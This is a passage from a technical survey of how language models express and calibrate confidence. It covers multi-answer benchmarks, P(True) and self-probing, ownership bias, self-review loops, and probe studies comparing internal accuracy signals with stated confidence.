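All these methods assume that no more than one answer is right. But "Name one person who received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1995" has two correct answers, Martin Perl and Frederick Reines. A model that is certain about both should give each a probability of 1, for a total of 2. If its probabilities have to sum to 1, it can give each only 0.5, which makes it look unsure of both. The 0.5 reflects how the model splits its choice between the two names rather than the chance that each is correct.

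Wang and colleagues, whose headache-drug example showed the same problem with repeated sampling, built a benchmark called MACE to measure it. Its 12,000 questions cover subjects such as awards, political offices and rivers, and each has one, two, four or six correct answers. The wording stays nearly the same as the number of correct answers changes. For awards, the researchers widen the range of years so that more winners qualify. The table gives accuracy and average confidence in percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

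| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence, plain request | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Confidence, Top-K | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Confidence, P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

As the questions became easier, Top-K confidence fell by 25 points. The model seems to have split its confidence among its guesses, even though the prompt doesn't ask for a total of 1. The gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 34 points to 5, but this doesn't show better calibration, because confidence fell while accuracy rose. On a mix of all four kinds of question, Top-K's AUROC was 0.484, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.607 on the single-answer questions alone. The plain request's AUROC fell much less, from 0.584 to 0.558. P(True), where the model judges one finished answer, fell from 0.729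 to 0.667 and remained well ahead of both.

Other large models behaved similarly. GPT-4o's Top-K confidence dropped from 89.6% with one correct answer to 67.4% with six, while its plain confidence dropped only from 92.1% to 88.5%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was the exception, but its Top-K confidence stayed near 96% throughout only because the model was extremely overconfident about everything.

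MACE's experiments did not include DINCO or the distribution prompt. The distribution prompt should have at least as much trouble as Top-K, since it requires the probabilities to sum to 1. DINCO is partly protected, because a rival answer counts only if it contradicts the main answer. But that depends on the small inference model classifying Perl and Reines as answers that can both be right, and nobody has tested how often it would.

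As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose drawing 20 samples and adding up the probabilities of all the answers instead of comparing them. On the mixed questions, this raised Llama's AUROC to 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement among samples. The method needs token probabilities, and it gives only one score per question, so a reply that names Perl gets the same confidence as a reply that names someone who never won.

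### When the rivals are poor

Listing alternatives also fails when the model can't produce good ones. Wang, Ma and Liu found this with Qwen3-4B on the competition problems in OlympiadBench. Accuracy fell from 73.4% with the plain request to 68.4% with two guesses and 67.0% with the distribution, while ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.281 and 0.305. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an implied average confidence of about 97% in all three cases, so listing alternatives lowered accuracy without lowering confidence. Their explanation is that a mathematical derivation leads to one result through steps that are each right or wrong. A model that has worked out an answer of 42 has no natural second candidate, so it adds other numbers only to fill the list.

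In principle, weak rivals do less damage in DINCO. If the model rates every rival near 0, the total stays close to the original rating and the confidence barely changes, so an overconfident answer stays overconfident. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also point out that a rival only has to be plausible to the model being tested. A jar of pickles is an unlikely thing for a Bond film to hide in a cello case, but the method is meant to detect the model's willingness to accept such an answer.

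But the ratings can be erratic. In one example, Qwen3-8B rated the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Chandni in *Chandni Chowk to China* at 0.07. The list of rivals also contained the same sentence with stray asterisks, which the model rated at 1.00. The two copies shared the weight of one claim, so the formatting alone added almost half a point to the total.

A more serious problem arises when the model accepts every rival. Asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, GPT-4.1 answered two with 100% confidence in the text-only version, but the correct answer is three. When it rated the other whole numbers from one to ten separately, it gave 100% to seven of them and 80% to the remaining two. Dividing by the total of 9.56 reduced its confidence to a sensible 0.10. But if a model gives nearly every candidate 100%, the result depends mainly on the length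 of the list. An answer with nine rivals ends up near 0.10 and one with four near 0.20, whether right or wrong.

This probably explains much of the text-only version's weak ranking on GPT-4.1. Its ECE was 0.161, far below the 0.547 of the rating alone, but any method that sharply lowers confidence would be expected to reduce ECE on a test this hard. Its AUROC of 0.605 was below both the rating's 0.644, which used token probabilities, and the 0.632 of the Top-K prompt, which needs only one call and no token probabilities. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text-only version beat both, with an AUROC of 0.697 against 0.617 and 0.566, so a user who sees only text would have to test it on their own model before paying for the extra calls.

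## Asking the model to judge its finished answer

DINCO gets its ratings by showing the model an answer and asking whether it is right. Asking that question alone is the simplest form of post-hoc self-assessment, and it can change only the confidence, not the answer. When Fang and colleagues added a self-assessment call for Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy stayed at about 39% while its average ECE fell from 0.534 to 0.277. AUROC barely changed, rising from 0.565 to 0.573.

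### What the second call contains

The versions differ mainly in how much of the earlier exchange the model sees and whether that text marks the answer as the model's own.

| Method | What the model sees when it judges | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The question and a "proposed answer" with no named author | The token probability of "True" |
| P(True) with samples | The same, plus other answers it gave to the question | The token probability of "True" |
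| Yes or No with a percentage | The question and the answer | A verdict and a number, as text |
| Second-turn request | The whole conversation, with the answer in the model's own turn | A number or a phrase |
| Self-probing | A new conversation with the question and a "possible answer" | A short analysis, then a number |

Fang's group calls its version Self-Cal and uses the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. A user who sees only the model's text output can ask for Yes or No and a percentage, but the percentage is ambiguous. "No, 80%" probably means an 80% chance that the answer is wrong, which is a confidence of 0.2, but a program that reads only the number would record 0.8. Asking for the probability that the answer is correct avoids this.

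In self-probing, unlike the second-turn request, the model judges the answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. Xiong and colleagues generate the answer in one chat, then ask in another, "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" The model briefly analyzes the answer before giving a number, so it still reasons, but about a candidate answer rather than an open question. Among their prompts, self-probing improved most consistently on the plain request with GPT-4, while Top-K did best with GPT-3.5.

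### P(True) and the benefit of seeing other samples

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, did arithmetic, solved GSM8K problems, filled in missing words in passages from the LAMBADA dataset, and wrote Python functions. The researchers sampled answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They showed the model the question, one proposed answer, and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and took the probability it assigned to "(A) True" as P(True).

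With a fixed prompt containing six invented examples, the 52-billion-parameter model separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Typical answers had a P(True) near 50%, and almost all the arithmetic answers, right or wrong, were above that. Using 20 examples from the task itself improved calibration a lot and AUROC less. Someone must first mark the answers in those examples as right or wrong, so this version no longer judges from the current question alone.

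Self-evaluation also improved, without any marked answers from the task, when the researchers drew five answers to the same question and listed them all as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the model has to judge Monroe. The list contains a better candidate, Jefferson, and the disagreement among the answers is a sign of doubt. The method improved self-evaluation significantly on all the short-answer tasks, but less on GSM8K and programming, where the answers are long.

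The list in effect adds vote frequency to the judge's prompt, so it requires several extra calls and can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each of their trivia questions. All three repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, so a judge would see no disagreement in those lists.

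Their results also show that P(True) can rank answers well even when it is too high or too low on average. DeepSeek's average confidence in its finished answers was 0.776, although 90.9% of them were right. Its AUROC was 0.920, but its ECE was 0.133, compared with 0.075 for Sonnet. On the much harder SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1's P(True) was far too high. Because the error can go either way, a user can't correct the confidence from a second call just by lowering it.

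### Knowing the answer and judging one

Kadavath's group also studied P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Like a confidence stated before any work on a problem, it is the chance that the model's answer will turn out to be right. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and $t(a)$ is the probability that $a$ is correct, then

$$P(\mathrm{IK})=\sum_a \pi(a)\,t(a).$$

Suppose a model answers the Humphry Davy question with "potassium" 70% of the time and "sodium" 30% of the time, and its evidence makes potassium 80% likely to be correct and sodium 20%. P(IK) is then $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.62$. Once the model has answered, its confidence should be 0.8 if it said potassium and 0.2 if it said sodium.

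P(IK) in this work also came from training rather than prompting. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it on 30 sampled answers per question. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on LAMBADA. It did respond sensibly to evidence. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% after a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame was added to the prompt.

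### Whether checking is easier than answering

One argument for judging afterwards is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Kadavath and colleagues found some support for this. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more accurate than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

But they also found that models have trouble judging their own answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from small models than when they came from large ones. The researchers suggest that a model's own samples may be close to the boundary of what it considers valid. This makes sense because a model produces a wrong answer only if it finds that answer at least somewhat plausible, so the mistakes it has to judge are mostly ones it is inclined to accept.

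Checking a factual answer also takes the same knowledge as giving it. To measure how well models check answers, Kim and Kang used the plain prompt for a guess and a probability, but filled in the guess themselves so that the model wrote only the probability. The guess was either the benchmark's reference answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question. The table shows average differences in stated confidence for their five open models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

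| Comparison | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|
| Correct answer over another model's wrong answer | 0.056 |
| The same, when the wrong answer is also a wrong option in the benchmark | 0.083 |
| Reference form of a correct answer over another accepted form | 0.114 |
| Model's own wrong answer over another model's wrong answer | 0.044 |

The form of a correct answer mattered about twice as much as whether an answer was correct. The comparison of forms used only TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of an answer. The reference form was also much closer to how the models wrote their own answers, so the models may have been responding to familiarity.

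The correct answer got more confidence than the plausible wrong one in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, gives the correct answer a score of 55%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The same models' confidence in their own answers had an average AUROC of 0.70 across different questions. They were evidently better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

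The test is hard because it includes only pairs where another model had made a mistake. The models also had to write a number without first analyzing the answer, which self-probing would have allowed. They still took some account of the answer, since average confidence was only 0.183 when Kim and Kang supplied the reference answer to an unrelated question. A second call to a small model can probably catch absurd answers, but users need help with plausible mistakes.

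### Whose answer the model thinks it is

The other argument for a separate call is that it keeps the model from being committed to its earlier reasoning. Xiong and colleagues designed self-probing around the observation that people find errors in other people's answers more easily than in their own, because they become fixed on one line of thought. In a new conversation, a language model has no previous line of thought to follow. In an ongoing one, the chat format marks which text came from the user and which from the model, so the model can treat an answer differently depending on whether it appears in the user's text or its own.

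Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this with the six post-trained models from their earlier comparison. They filled in one of the four options of an MMLU question as the answer and asked the model for its confidence in that answer, repeating this for every option. In one version, the answer appeared in the model's own turn, and the next user message asked about "your answer". In the other, a single user message contained both the question and the answer. They asked for confidence as P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

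The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Each cell below lists the drop in average confidence, then the drop in ECE, when the answer came from the user.

| Models and questions | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 0.158, 0.098 | 0.181, 0.179 | 0.268, 0.261 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 0.075, 0.063 | 0.165, 0.148 | 0.196, 0.181 |
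| Six open models, GSM8K | 0.195, 0.142 | 0.101, 0.080 | 0.135, 0.139 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 0.094, 0.071 | 0.080, 0.063 | 0.109, 0.080 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 0.076, 0.077 | 0.112, 0.087 | 0.222, 0.113 |

The averages combine models that differed widely. On MMLU, with confidence expressed as a percentage, changing the author lowered the confidence of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 0.354 but that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by only 0.015.

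As a simple fix, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose copying the model's answer into a user message before asking about it. Self-probing already does something similar, but the second-turn request leaves the answer in the model's turn.

The fix mostly improves the level of confidence. For percentages on MMLU, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as average confidence, as it would if the model had subtracted the same amount from its confidence in every answer. The experiment includes no AUROC, and plots of the individual answers show no clear separation between right and wrong ones under either framing. Where confidence was less inflated, lowering it helped less. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, average P(True) fell by 0.164 but ECE fell by only 0.002, so some of the model's probabilities must have become too low.

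Much overconfidence also remained. The confidences for the four options should add up to 100%. When the answers seemed to come from the model, the totals were between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When the answers came from the user, the totals were still between 135% and 243%.

The cause is less certain than the name "ownership bias" suggests. The two prompts also differ in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), and any of these differences could affect the model's stated confidence. On MMLU, the model would never have chosen most of the answers that the prompt presented as its own, so the test measures the effect of labeling an answer as the model's, not the effect of the model having written it. The results do rule out a simple tendency to agree with the user, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers.

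Removing the label also doesn't make the model an independent judge of its answer. Kim and Kang never told their models who had written anything, yet when a model had got a question wrong, it was about as confident in its own answer as in the correct one. They point out that the model may simply agree with its own beliefs. A new conversation can remove a commitment that comes from the earlier text, but the model still has the knowledge that produced the mistake.

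### Holding on to an answer and giving it up

The first answer also affects whether the model will change its mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then presented advice as coming from another model with a stated accuracy and asked for a final answer. The adviser was fictitious, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They showed Gemma its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

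Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Some of the changes in the hidden condition came from random sampling at temperature 1. But when the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence in that answer, which the researchers measured from token probabilities after temperature scaling.

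Disagreement had a strong effect in the other direction. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses a. By Bayes' rule, the probability of b should fall to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.63.$$

If the adviser had chosen b, the model's confidence should rise to about 0.90. The model should keep its answer in both cases. Kumaran and colleagues found that, relative to this calculation, models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. They report both this imbalance and the attachment to a visible answer in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

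The wording of a second call can therefore raise or lower the model's confidence. Showing the model its own answer encourages it to keep that answer, while implying a mistake encourages it to change it. In earlier work, *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models performed worse after a user challenged their answers. Asking a neutral question about an answer without saying who wrote it avoids both kinds of pressure.

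### Repeated self-review

Some methods also let the model revise its answer after judging it. In Self-Refine, a model writes feedback on its answer and uses it to revise the answer, possibly several times. In Reflexion, a model reflects in writing on a failed attempt before trying again. Both were popular in 2023 as ways to improve answers, and either could in principle lead to better-informed confidence.

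Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the basic loop without outside help. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in context. The table gives accuracy in percent. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
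|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

The GPT-4 and Llama results come from 200 questions per dataset, so chance could explain a difference of two or three points but not the large drops. GPT-3.5 mostly kept its GSM8K answers, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer may have pushed it toward one of those options.

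A strong model has little to gain from review and much to lose. If its accuracy is $a$, and a review repairs a share $w$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $r$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,w-a\,r.$$

At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, this is positive only if $r$ is less than about 1/21 of $w$. A review that corrected half of the wrong answers would still lower accuracy if it made more than 2.4% of the right ones wrong.

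Earlier work had reported gains from self-correction, and Huang, Chen and colleagues traced them to the experiments' design. Reflexion used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. This makes $r$ zero, and accuracy can't fall. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA this way, but the method can't be used on questions whose answers aren't already known.

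Self-Refine's gain on a constrained writing task came from its feedback prompt, which described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When researchers put the fuller description into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without review, and review lowered the score to 75.1.

Generating new answers may be a better use of the extra model calls than judging finished ones. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their GSM8K answers for two rounds, they produced nine responses in total and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

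These results come from 2023 models and cover only accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also measured calibration over several rounds of feedback and revision on MMLU. It compared Llama 2 7B with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, and took confidence from token probabilities. Llama 2 mostly got worse with each round. The reasoning model's accuracy dipped at first with a basic prompt but then improved, so the finding that review lowers accuracy doesn't hold for every newer model.

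Huang, Li and colleagues report that calibration still got worse, with ECE generally rising over the rounds. By the fifth round, the reasoning model's high-confidence answers were less accurate than in the first, and Llama 2 was more overconfident at the top of its confidence range. Chain of thought tended to keep ECE lower, particularly for Llama 2. Two small models are weak evidence for how frontier models behave, but they show that answers can improve without calibration improving.

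### Why review can raise confidence without raising accuracy

A review is useful evidence only if it comes out differently for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a set of questions, and its review approves 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The probability that an approved answer is right is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.6}{0.9\times0.6+0.8\times0.4}\approx0.63.$$

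The approval should therefore raise confidence by about three points. If the model treats its review as the opinion of an independent expert who approves only 10% of wrong answers, the same calculation gives 0.93. A second approval counted the same way gives 0.99, although still only 60% of the answers are right.

Language models are prone to this mistake for several reasons. The review comes from the same knowledge as the answer, so a model that misremembers a date will probably approve the answer based on it. The approval then stays in the conversation, and the model treats it as evidence in its next judgment. Yoon's editing experiment, described earlier, showed that a model becomes more confident when its reasoning contains only support for the answer. Each round also adds another copy of the answer in the model's own turn, and Kumaran's and Sanz-Guerrero's results both suggest that this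 alone raises confidence.

Reviewing an answer can add information when the model does something new, such as recalculating a sum by another method. Running a program or looking up a source adds more, because the result doesn't depend on what the model already believes. Telling the model to "check your answer" is a poor substitute for these checks if it only summarizes its first argument.

If a calibrated model reviews a set of answers without changing them, its confidence should rise for some and fall for others, but the average should stay about the same. This can be checked without knowing the correct answers. In the example, the model approves 86% of answers, and its confidence in those should move to about 0.63. Its confidence in the remaining 14% should move to about 0.43, which keeps the average at 0.60. If average confidence in the same answers rises after a review, the model was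 either underconfident before or is now counting the same evidence twice.

### When to recalibrate

Huang, Li and colleagues also tested whether temperature scaling could undo the damage. They used a trained version, in which a small auxiliary model sets the temperature for each task, and applied it once before the rounds of review, after every round, or once at the end.

In their abstract, they call calibration after every round the most effective schedule, but in their detailed results and conclusion they favor a single correction at the end, which had a markedly lower ECE than the other two schedules. For Llama 2, correcting at the start or after every round left ECE substantially higher than review with no correction. They suggest that each revision shifts the model's confidence away from the corrected level.

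A correction fitted to first answers describes how those answers relate to the truth, but five rounds of review change both the answers and the model's confidence in them. Anyone who uses review should therefore fit the correction to the final answers, with the exact prompts and number of rounds they plan to use.

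## What the stated number draws on inside the model

Many of the prompts described so far lower a model's confidence without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A better prompt can help only if the model has better information about its own accuracy than it reports. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) noted that there was no scientific consensus on what a written confidence represents or where it comes from. Researchers have since studied this in open models, whose internal calculations they can read and change.

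### Whether confidence depends on the answer

A confidence estimate that depends only on the question can measure how hard the question is, but not whether a particular answer is right. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested whether the confidence a model writes also depends on the answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers filled in. For TriviaQA, they used up to 30 answers sampled from the model itself, and for two multiple-choice datasets, they used the listed options. After each answer, they recorded the probability of every confidence level the model could write, such as the digits 0 to 9.

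They compared these distributions in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Most pairs had values near zero, with a long tail of larger ones. The pattern was the same when Seo and colleagues paired a correct answer with a wrong one, so it did not arise only because two wrong answers should get similar confidence.

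In this test, two distributions count as similar when the divergence between them is at most 0.1, which is a loose standard. Suppose a model writes 9 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2 after one answer, and each with probability 0.5 after another. The divergence is only about 0.05, but on a scale where 9 means certainty, average confidence drops from 0.91 to 0.78. So although the test shows that the answer's effect is usually small, it doesn't show that there is no effect.

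Seo's group also replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, and the models still mostly stated high confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result in two models that take images as well as text. Confidence fell modestly as the researchers hid more of the trajectory leading to the answer, then rose again when they hid all of it.

A prompt can tell the model to consider its answer before rating it. Seo and colleagues compared this instruction with ADVICE, their method for training a model to give different confidence levels to right and wrong answers to the same question. Each table cell gives ECE, then AUROC, on TriviaQA.

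| Model | Plain request | Told to consider its answer | ADVICE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169, 0.562 | 0.121, 0.597 | 0.104, 0.770 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.328, 0.516 | 0.276, 0.528 | 0.145, 0.747 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.219, 0.527 | 0.214, 0.539 | 0.062, 0.774 |

The instruction barely improved AUROC, while training raised it by more than 0.2 with little change in accuracy. These results don't prove Seo and colleagues' claim that ignoring the answer was the main cause of overconfidence. ConfTuner, a rival method that trains confidence to match whether the model's answers are right, reached an AUROC of 0.827 with Gemma without targeting the model's tendency to ignore its answer.

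### A judgment formed before the request

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked when a model forms its confidence. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. If activations just after the answer control the confidence rating, the model must have formed some judgment before it reached the request for a rating.

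They had Gemma 3 27B answer TriviaQA questions, then showed it each question and answer again, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence phrases without reasoning. They then changed the activations at the line break in several ways:

- **Steering.** They took the average difference in activations between 25 answers rated "almost certain" and 25 rated "no chance". Adding it at the line break raised confidence, and subtracting it lowered confidence.
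- **Restoring.** When they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, high confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the loss. Doing the same one token later recovered nothing.
- **Swapping.** Activations taken from a low-confidence answer to another question lowered the rating, and those from a high-confidence answer raised it.

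The researchers also blocked later tokens from drawing on earlier ones. The rating changed in about 70% of cases when nothing after the answer could draw on it, but in only 40% when the line break after the answer still could. The model produces its rating at the last token of the prompt, and blocking that token from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. The model was apparently retrieving a judgment it had already stored. Most of these effects were partial, and the researchers describe this route as the main one but not the only one.

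The stored judgment is also more than a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in written confidence, and activations at the line break explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues call this a richer evaluation of the answer, but the written rating predicted correctness less well than the answer's average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the additional variation could be bias. For example, their prompt told Gemma that it had provided the answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that such a label alone raises confidence.

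### Whether these findings conflict

Seo's models stayed confident without an answer, while Gemma 3's confidence collapsed. These results may not conflict, because the studies removed the answer in different ways. A model may treat padding as a gap but averaged tokens as a nonsensical answer. Kumaran's group also used a larger model and ran this test only on answers that had started with high confidence. Their model's ratings were already somewhat informative, while the AUROC of Seo's untrained models was between 0.50 and 0.56.

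More importantly, the studies measured different kinds of dependence. A model can draw on the answer's tokens to produce its confidence and still state almost the same confidence for any plausible answer. This fits Kim and Kang's results, described earlier, in which an answer to an unrelated question got very low confidence, but a correct answer got only slightly more than a plausible wrong one.

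In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly and replaced each wrong answer with the correct one before asking for confidence. The models' tendency toward high numbers fell sharply in some cases, rose in others and barely changed in the rest. The answer affected confidence, but a correct answer didn't reliably raise it.

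The findings are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues show where the model gets its rating, and Seo and colleagues show that the rating often fails to distinguish between answers the model might plausibly give.

### An accuracy signal the number doesn't follow

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, searched the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B for information about accuracy that the stated number leaves out. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and measured the share that were right. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict that share from the activations just before the model began to answer.

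In the base version of Qwen, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model wrote when asked only how likely it was to solve the problem. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they match, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, and the cosine for these two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Since a model could encode the same information along several directions, Miao and Ungar also removed ten directions that predicted accuracy. They could still predict the written confidence almost as well as before.

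They conclude that the information is in the model but the written number doesn't reflect it. To correct this, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the written number toward it. On competition mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These values compare average confidence over 50 samples with the share of 50 attempts that were right, so they aren't comparable with ECE for single answers. The probe also needed labelled answers for training, so the result doesn't show that a prompt could get the model to use the same information.

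Prompts easily changed the stated number. To get confidence levels from about 10% to nearly 100%, Miao and Ungar added notes such as "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities." A note like this changes how the model talks about its ability but gives it no information about the problem. SteerConf, a prompting method that combines answers given under cautious and confident instructions, lowered ECE for Mistral and Qwen but raised it from 0.149 to 0.463 for Llama.

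Miao and Ungar found that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When the model also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the confidence rating before the solution, and they took the activations before the model had written anything. The result is a reason not to ask for a rating and then a solution in the same reply, but it is little evidence about prompts that ask for confidence after the reasoning.

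The weak link between confidence and accuracy persists in newer reasoning models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score lowered ECE but didn't raise AUROC. Even direct training can therefore bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy overall without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

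### Errors a model makes consistently

A probe that predicts accuracy could be detecting what the model knows, or it could have learned which kinds of question the model usually gets right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to separate these possibilities. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, and tested them on topics left out of the training. The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the models' written confidence before training and 0.73 for the trained estimate afterwards.

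They compared each estimate with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favored. With $M$ options and probabilities $p_j$,

$$\text{consistency}=1+\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\ln p_j}{\ln M}.$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always chooses the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

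The estimates followed accuracy on arithmetic questions much like those in training. For Qwen3.5-9B, their correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlation was higher with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many of these questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing. The estimates of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when the models were tested on medicine or general science. Across 38,581 test questions, the estimates followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

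Yax and colleagues explain this by comparing a model's view of itself with an outside observer's. A model can detect how divided it is on any question, but it has to learn from past results which subjects it gets wrong. A false belief learned from inaccurate text can be as firm as a true one, so a mistake based on it may be impossible to detect from inside. (Such mistakes aren't rare. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that 13.4% of errors were stable and nearly unanimous across runs.) The experiments used small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models may have more information to draw on.

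This also makes the claim of a reporting failure less certain. Miao and Ungar trained their accuracy probe on each model's results, so the probe may have partly learned which problems the model tends to fail. The model's activations can contain the features that identify those problems without representing that the model fails them.

### What this predicts for prompts

Seo's results suggest that asking a model to think about only the finished answer it is judging would help little. Rating rival answers separately should help more, because it shows when the model would accept whichever answer it is given. DINCO's improvement in AUROC is consistent with this.

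Kumaran's results favor asking for confidence after the answer, because the model forms its judgment as it processes the answer. They give less reason to expect a second call to help much if it adds no new evidence. Such a call can still change the number, since Gemma's ratings in its original reply and in the later prompt correlated at only 0.63. The most relevant result for reasoning first comes from Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Information about its eventual confidence increased during its reasoning and was strongest at the end. Written reasoning can therefore affect the judgment, and should improve it when it brings up facts or alternatives that bear on the answer.

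If Miao and Ungar are right, telling a model to be cautious should mostly change the level of its stated confidence. To improve discrimination, a prompt has to make the stated number follow the accuracy signal more closely. They have shown that this is possible with a trained probe, but not yet with a prompt.

Neither family of prompts is likely to help much with firm false beliefs. A model asked to reason first will often build on the belief, and one asked to judge its answer afterward will approve it. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions the same way every time it is asked, gets 90 right, and has no internal sign of which 10 are wrong. The best it can do is give every answer a confidence of 0.9. That would be perfectly calibrated, but the model can't tell from any single question that the right number is 0.9 rather than 0.99.

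## The two approaches compared on the same questions

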